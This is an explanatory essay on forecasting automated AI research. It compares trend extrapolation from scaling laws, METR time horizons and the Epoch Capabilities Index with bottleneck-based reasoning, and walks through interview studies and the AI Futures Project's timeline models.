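# Trend Extrapolation and Bottleneck Reasoning in Forecasts of Automated AI Research

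## What is being forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to running and interpreting experiments, without needing people. In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once people had built a machine smarter than themselves, because such a machine could design a better one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Good to OpenAI's announced goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. In 2026 chief scientists and cofounders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which Anthropic's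 Jack Clark reproduced in full.

Forecasters disagree about how close AI research is to being automated. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, notes that researchers' dates for the automation of all their own tasks range from years to centuries. People who try to narrow that range reason in two main ways. Some extend a measured trend until it reaches a level that would count as automation. Others identify something that research requires and AI systems lack, and doubt any date until somebody shows how to supply it. Part of the spread is unrelated to method, because forecasters are often dating different events.

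### What AI researchers do

AI research has two broad parts, implementation and direction. Implementation means writing code, debugging it and running experiments. Direction, which people in the field usually call research taste, means deciding which problems are worth solving and which experiments are worth running, then judging what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two in order to test a model's judgement independently of its coding.

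Job titles at frontier labs follow roughly the same line. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get scarce computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments and build datasets, though in practice the roles overlap. Toner and colleagues also rank the work from what looks easiest to automate to what looks hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Automating the first two would automate implementation. Full automation also requires the last two, where they expect little data on progress until shortly before it happens.

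The two parts take up very different amounts of researchers' time. The eight AI researchers whom Owen interviewed for the research institute Epoch AI described both as vital, but planning and forming hypotheses were apparently quick, while engineering was slow and remained central even to senior people's work. An AI system that handled only the engineering could therefore take over a large share of researchers' hours while leaving every decision to them.

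### What would count as automation

Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" (research and development) for any use of AI that speeds up work on AI. By that definition, it already exists. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a more demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. People at that company could still be choosing the experiments. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also includes a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the research taste of the top human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete. Other forecasts don't separate coding from research taste. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives one date for both in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*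 (2026).

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, starts instead from how much output a field would lose if all the people left. Farming has always stood to lose all of it, since even tractors have needed drivers. Cotra uses *adequacy* for the point at which AI agents alone in a lab would first make some progress, even if with great difficulty. *Parity* comes when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would speed progress up, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer.

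A lab could run without people at any of these thresholds, but how well it ran would depend on the threshold, and so does the forecast date. In 2026, Cotra guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more year. The same forecaster could therefore honestly answer "two years" or "five", depending on the threshold. Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, which is the time within which they think the event is as likely as not to happen. The lowest threshold may also pass unnoticed, because no lab would bother to hand its research to AI systems that were only just adequate.

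### The two methods

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a frontier-lab researcher who did most of such a calculation in an interview. The length of software task that AI agents could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, seemed to be doubling about every four months, and reaching a 40-hour task might take another five doublings. That would take twenty months from the interview in August or September 2025, which gives a date in spring 2027. If the trend held, the researcher said, "you can put it on a calendar". The calculation assumes that the doubling will continue and that a 40-hour task is the right threshold, but it doesn't require knowing how the next models will work.

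Bottleneck reasoning is forecasting by naming an ability or resource the goal requires and asking whether and when anyone will supply it. One of Owen's interviewees gave an example. Suppose you ask an AI agent to implement and test a method from a paper, and the agent reports a failure. The method may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake. As long as nobody can tell which, a person has to check, however quickly the agent writes code. The forecast then depends on what would make agents reliable and whether anyone is close to achieving it. The bottleneck can also be a resource, such as data or computing power.

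It is hard to choose between these styles of argument by waiting for new evidence, because each side can interpret the same evidence differently. After a workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues doubted that evidence could settle in advance whether AI progress would be rapid or reach a plateau. AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau could see this as a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could blame clumsy software tools that would soon be fixed. As AI systems took over more tasks, those who expected rapid progress could see momentum, while those who expected a plateau could suspect that these were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and checkable results, and that progress would stall after them.

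### Asking the researchers

Owen interviewed eight AI researchers in an early attempt to find out where they disagree. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four fell in between. Participants named reliability, open-ended planning, the use of long contexts, depth of reasoning and novelty as obstacles. All eight expected engineering to drive any automation in those five years, and they differed mainly over when AI would be good enough at engineering.

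A year later, the debate had moved to later stages of automation, at least among the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI systems help with programming, then work more autonomously, and eventually become capable of scientific discovery. The researchers disagreed about how clear the rest of that path looked.

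The interviewers invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of them by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops on subjects such as AI for code and self-improving models at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

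Most lab researchers saw a clear path that incremental improvement would be enough to follow. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. Former lab staff were divided, while most participants from industry and nonprofits saw major obstacles. Some of this disagreement may come from participants picturing different things. The interviewers deliberately used a loose definition, AI systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, and it is easier to believe in a clear path to that than to a lab that runs without people.

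Two academics illustrate the two views. A professor described AI research as a huge search through design choices, which AI could carry out given enough computing power. The professor said of work at the level of a PhD student, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them". A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with "groundbreaking paradigm shifting ideas", arguing that there is often no way to recognise such an idea before it succeeds.

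Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought the difficulty was validation, since an AI system can generate any number of ideas but telling good ones from bad is hard. The PhD student gave a reason to expect this difficulty to last: most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, experts with decades of experience struggle to identify those few, and machine-learning models tend to learn the typical case rather than the exception. Participants also discussed resources, mentioning computing power in 11 interviews and data in five.

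Participants also had explanations for the gap between labs and universities. People at the labs pointed to daily experience. One described colleagues comparing the present with two years earlier, and with two years before that, and remembering that the objections raised each time "just turned out to be false". Others mentioned selection, since "deep believers" often leave academia for a frontier lab. More sceptical participants answered that labs depend on investors rather than reviewers and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics described a sceptical culture shaped by decades of unkept promises about AI and by a peer-review system that rewards criticism. One PhD student said that anyone in academia who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

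Only the first of these explanations is evidence about AI. The others are reasons someone might hold a view whether or not it is true, and some apply to each side. The daily experience deserves some weight, because lab staff often use new models before the public does. But in 2025 AI was most useful to them in engineering, especially coding, while most of the doubts were about research ideas.

The study is better evidence of how people reason than of how common each view is. The sample was not random, roughly six in seven of the people invited did not take part, and a search for papers on recursive self-improvement finds people who are already interested in it. There were only seven lab researchers and nine academics, so replacing two or three participants could have changed the results. Field alone developed the categories for the transcripts, and no second reader checked them. For the charts,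 including the one comparing lab staff with academics, the researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to identify each participant's position from an anonymised transcript. Some participants were Anthropic employees. Field and colleagues present the results as a description of views at one moment and claim no consensus.

### Employers and methods

Where people work is a poor guide to how they will argue. The professor who saw no obstacle also told Field and colleagues that scepticism "is like a cultural thing in academia". The PhD student who doubted that language models could produce great ideas still expected AI systems to find markedly more efficient ways of pre-training models (the first and broadest stage of training) within a year or two.

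Lab researchers reason from bottlenecks too. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined a company where each member of staff had 30 AI copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which amounts to 900 times the labour. Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit, and the group guessed that overall progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast as today. The exercise assumes full automation, so it bears on what happens afterwards rather than on when full automation will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) go further in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by RAND researchers. They report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and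 looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Many forecasters use both methods. The AI Futures Project starts from the trend in task length to estimate when its Automated Coder will arrive, then adds a separate stage for research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, is "very unimpressed" by most talk of limits to current methods, but finds two of them plausible: AI systems may be poor at learning continually on the job and at learning from little data. He is not sure that AI research needs either ability to speed up dramatically. Eli Lifland, a colleague, moved the model's median date from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data.

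*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay forecasting slow change over decades. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people from both sides agree that there is a gap between scoring high on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, and being useful in a real job, but they disagree about how large it is.

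## The case for extending measured trends

To extend a trend, you need a quantity that people have measured in much the same way for years and that has changed steadily enough to fit a line to. In AI, the steadiest such quantity is the error language models make during training.

### Scaling laws

A language model trains by predicting the next fragment of text, over and over. Developers score its predictions with a number they call the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the fragment that actually comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links this loss to the resources that go into training. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

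L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. Computing power enters through N and D, because the computation a training run needs is roughly proportional to their product. E is the error that would remain however large the model grew, since nobody can fully predict text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from several hundred smaller runs. They put α at about 0.34, which means that ten times as many parameters remove a little over half of the error that comes from the model's limited size. Each further tenfold increase removes the same fraction of what is left, which is why the relationship is called a power law.

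The formula works well for its purpose. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs that have predictive value.

A model's loss is an average over all the text, and only a tiny share of that text depends on a given skill, such as noticing a bug in a program. The loss can therefore fall smoothly while the ability to find bugs stays the same or improves suddenly. Long tasks further weaken the link between loss and ability. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A small, steady improvement in per-step reliability looks like a sudden new ability, and you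 can't tell from the loss beforehand how many steps a useful job has or how reliable each one must be.

The formula also contains no dates, so a forecaster has to guess how quickly companies will spend. It covers only the first stage of training, but much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. For these reasons, people forecasting what AI systems will be able to do prefer to measure AI capabilities directly.

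### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. They take from seconds to about 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

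Professionals with around five years' experience then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't dominate. They had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those.

Next, each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures:

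p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit estimates h and β for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a ratio of five, an agent with a five-hour 50% horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, the agent would succeed at 20% of 25-hour tasks.

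A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours; agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

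The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time of the 80% horizon was almost the same.

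### The trend up to November 2026

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's doubling times for the old and new task sets, fitted to different groups of models. The last column shows how long a five-hour horizon would take to reach 167 hours, a working month, at each doubling time.

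| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | From 5 to 167 hours, at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 33 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 22 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 15 months |

METR did not re-test the oldest models, so the top row reuses their old horizons. In the other rows, part of the acceleration comes from the change in tasks. On the new task set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new estimates raised the measured pace since 2023 by about a fifth, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

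The next revision came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a larger set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended work, including judgement tasks on which models did much worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

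The estimates of 7 months, 4.3 months (the 131 days above) and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they do not form a single series that shows steady acceleration. The seven-month figure for the whole record has barely changed, but the models released since 2024 sit above the old trend line on every set of tasks METR has used.

### Trouble at the top of the scale

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a set level, so estimating it requires tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. Time Horizon 1.1 had no tasks over 30 hours. Once an agent could do most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depended on how the fitted curve continued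 beyond the data.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already close to that edge. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In METR's (2026) analysis of its own statistics, a researcher altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved the record, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length than the steeper curve fitted without them. In another check, excluding publicly available tasks cut the horizon to just over seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of optimisation problems among them.

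The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It believes four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. These errors matter most for the longest tasks, because the longest estimates tend to be too high. METR's rough correction would cut the best models' horizons by 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

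Errors of this size affect the estimated horizons much more than their doubling times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted in November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, including the attempts in which people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down without changing slope. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope. One possible source of such an error, which ErnestScribbler says the public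 data can't rule out, is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true trend would then be steeper than the measured one.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), make a different criticism in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They ask whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, and their version better predicted results on held-out tasks. It was almost flat between two minutes and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both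 are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that nothing guarantees the same relationship for longer tasks, where the line could turn flat or steep again. This is the more awkward objection for someone extending the trend, because it concerns tasks that nobody has measured yet.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. A working month of 167 hours is 33.4 times as long, or about 5.1 doublings. At seven months per doubling, reaching it would take about 35 months, until autumn 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until spring 2027.

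If the starting figure was wrong by the full factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the date would move by about eight months at the slow rate and four at the fast one. The choice between the two rates moves it by 17 months. Kwa and colleagues also show, with a longer forecast, that the growth rate matters more than the starting point. From o1's horizon of 39 minutes, they needed about eight doublings to reach a month, which would take 4.8 years at the historical rate. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

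By November 2026 the reported horizon was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in the year after Opus 4.5, which is close to the fast rate, although the tasks changed during that year. A working month is only two doublings from 40 hours.

All of this concerns software tasks that a program can score. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter on companies' own research work.

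### A second trend

A trend on one set of tasks might reflect something peculiar to those tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, draws on many benchmarks and makes no use of human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

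score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D the score is 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. From 1,324 scores, the researchers estimated C for 179 models, and D and α for 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. This gets around the problem that the best models often reach the top of a benchmark within months, after which it is no longer informative.

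The fit uses no release dates. When the results were plotted against time, the capability of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizons accounted for about 85% of the variation. Under that relationship, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four to five months. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend three years, to October 2028, and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend.

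The two measures are built very differently, so their agreement gives the trend some support. But they cover the same companies' models, and most of the benchmarks in ECI are also tests with checkable answers. If models are improving faster on such tests than on other tasks, neither trend will show it. A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the published index, which rescales the score. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164.

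### Why a trend might last

Forecasters can reasonably extend a curve without knowing exactly what produces it. If progress comes from hundreds of modest improvements in chips, data, training methods and the software around the model, no single one matters much, and the total can be regular even though each part is unpredictable. When one route to better models stalls, companies with billions at stake also put money and people into another, which can keep the trend going.

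AI research has always faced obstacles, and the fitted slope already includes the time researchers lost to past ones. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts by an older and a newer model. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already not worked. For o1, a year later, the count was 2 of 32. This looping was a serious weakness, and a forecaster in 2023 could have cited it as the reason AI agents would never manage long tasks. It mostly went away, with no visible break in the trend line. A forecaster who now lowers a forecast to account for the latest obstacle risks counting obstacles twice, unless this one is worse than earlier ones.

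In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on 62 other technologies. They used six formulas to predict later costs from earlier cost and production data. The most accurate was Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well, even though its only input is time. This worked because production tended to grow exponentially, which made time a good stand-in for it. The result is encouraging for people who extend AI trends by date, but time can replace the real inputs only while those inputs keep growing at their usual pace.

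Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly such forecasts go bad in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, from 2016. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year brings the average improvement plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is how many years of data went into it. The τ term is there because shocks pile up. The τ²/m term is there because the forecaster has estimated the average improvement from a limited record, and any mistake in it compounds. With six years of data, the typical error three years ahead is about twice the error one year ahead, and six years ahead it is more than three times as large. The time-horizon record is about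 seven years long. Forecasts of a year or two are therefore on much firmer ground than forecasts of a decade, even if nothing about the process changes.

The comparison makes AI forecasts look a little more reliable than they are. Technologies with long price records are the ones that stayed in production. The cost of solar panels also fell by only about 10% a year, whereas time horizons more than tripled each year even at the slow rate, so an error in the estimated growth rate leads to a large error in the predicted time horizon much sooner.

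### When the drivers change

The formula also assumes a constant average rate of improvement, and in AI the rate has probably changed. Until 2024 most gains came from larger training runs. After that, companies also scaled up reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power while answering. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024, and notes that ECI sped up at about the same time. It argues that the fast pace these changes brought is temporary. A company could quickly multiply the computing power it used for reinforcement learning while that was a small part of its computing budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The essay therefore expected a return towards seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The figures reported in November 2026 showed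 no such slowdown.

Even if growth returned completely to the old rate, the gains would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, models' horizons would be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. At the old rate, models would need another two years to reach the same horizons.

Computing power as a whole could run short too. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and that several more such increases in five years may not be possible. They expect this to slow the trend somewhat, though better algorithms would make up part of the difference. AI systems that help with AI research would steepen the trend. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's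 models on a benchmark score called AECI. METR thought AI had probably caused much of that acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

If the drivers of progress have changed, it makes sense to fit only recent models, because the older data describe a process that no longer exists. But a shorter record makes the slope less certain, as Farmer and Lafond's formula implies. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend, which was based on seven models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. Five months later,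 METR's estimate from new tasks was 89 days for the period since the start of 2024. No statistical rule determines where the fit should begin. The choice depends on what the forecaster thinks has been driving progress, so even extrapolation requires some theory.

Growth could also be following an S-curve that only looks exponential so far. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still at 90% of its original rate, so a doubling time of 7 months would have lengthened to only 7.8 months, well within the uncertainty of the original estimate. METR doesn't fit such curves to its data, arguing that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that tiny changes in the early points would produce very different ceilings. Those are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they aren't evidence that none exists.

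This matters more the further ahead a forecast reaches. Suppose a horizon of 40 hours is doubling every 3.6 months and will level off at 400 hours, but nobody knows about the ceiling. Under an exponential forecast, the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) in about seven and a half months, while on the S-curve it takes almost nine. The same forecast has the horizon reaching a working year (2,000 hours) in about 20 months, although on the S-curve it never gets that high.

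## From a trend line to a date for automated research

To get a date from a trend line, a forecaster has to choose a threshold. If the working-week horizon of November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month in the summer of 2027 and ten working years in the summer of 2029. Forecasters' thresholds span most of that range. The lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed chose 40 hours. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses months-long research projects as the test. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once required a three-year horizon at 80% reliability instead of 50%.

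The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its answer several times since April 2025, so its models show how much the answer depends on this choice.

### The time-horizon anchor

The AI Futures Project released its first timelines model alongside *AI 2027*. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, only much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's methods simply extended METR's trend.

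The AI Futures Model of December 2025 forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive instead. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecaster picks the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which the project calls an anchor. The model converts that horizon into an amount of effective compute, then simulates how long the leading company will take to reach it.

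In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this anchor has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. An engineer's job differs from one long task scored by a program, so an agent could finish year-long tasks of METR's kind and still be a poor replacement for a colleague who remembers why the team dropped an approach. But a horizon of a few weeks might be enough if a company can cut its projects into week-long pieces.

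The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work. Horizons on those two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or more than five doublings, which is close to two years of progress at four months per doubling.

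AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removed about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the doubling time he was then using. The change was reasonable, but it was a judgement about one model, and nobody had measured what an engineer's job requires.

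### Growth faster than exponential

The other weakness of the horizon anchor is that the shape of the curve is disputed. If the curve is superexponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Doubling times may shrink if AI speeds up AI research, but the dispute is mainly about whether horizons would grow superexponentially even without that help. They might, if going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. A more abstract argument is that an AI system that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such a system is ever going to exist, growth must become superexponential at some point, though the argument doesn't show when.

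The choice makes an enormous difference to the forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. An ordinary exponential with the same starting pace would have doubled ten times by then, a thousandfold increase. The formula doesn't include the present horizon, which is awkward for a method whose appeal is that it rests on measurements. It gives the same date whether today's agents can handle tasks of one hour or one second.

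In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal argued that the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* timelines model had little support in theory or in METR's data. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that titotal had found real mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They acknowledged that a graph they had circulated didn't closely represent the model's typical trajectory, and they dropped one argument for superexponential growth, about the difference between companies' public and internal models. They also liked titotal's analysis showing that their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, didn't fit the growth in time horizons. They did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusion about superhuman coders, though AI Futures Project later said that some of them had been useful in building the replacement model.

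Titotal had a good case on the data. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one of the model's developers wrote that the superexponential option rested mainly on conceptual reasons and that the evidence barely distinguished the two curves. The original forecast had nonetheless given them equal weight. People still disagree about how much a conceptual argument should count when the data do so little to settle the question.

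Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests this more directly by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three measures, including ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon, had sped up. Two straight lines with different slopes fit those three best, and the change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On a logarithmic scale, this means that growth switched from one constant doubling time to a shorter one. This is evidence against a curve that has been bending all along, but it can't rule out one that starts to bend at horizons of months or years, where the conceptual argument is strongest.

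### Uplift and revenue

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two anchors that make no use of time horizons. The one they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If AI gives no help, uplift is 1, so the quantity they extend is uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. Their simplest model assumes that this part grows exponentially. The time left until the Automated Coder is then

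time = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is uplift now, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus one.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months shortens the wait to 15 months and moves the date to November 2027. The table changes one input at a time.

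| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |

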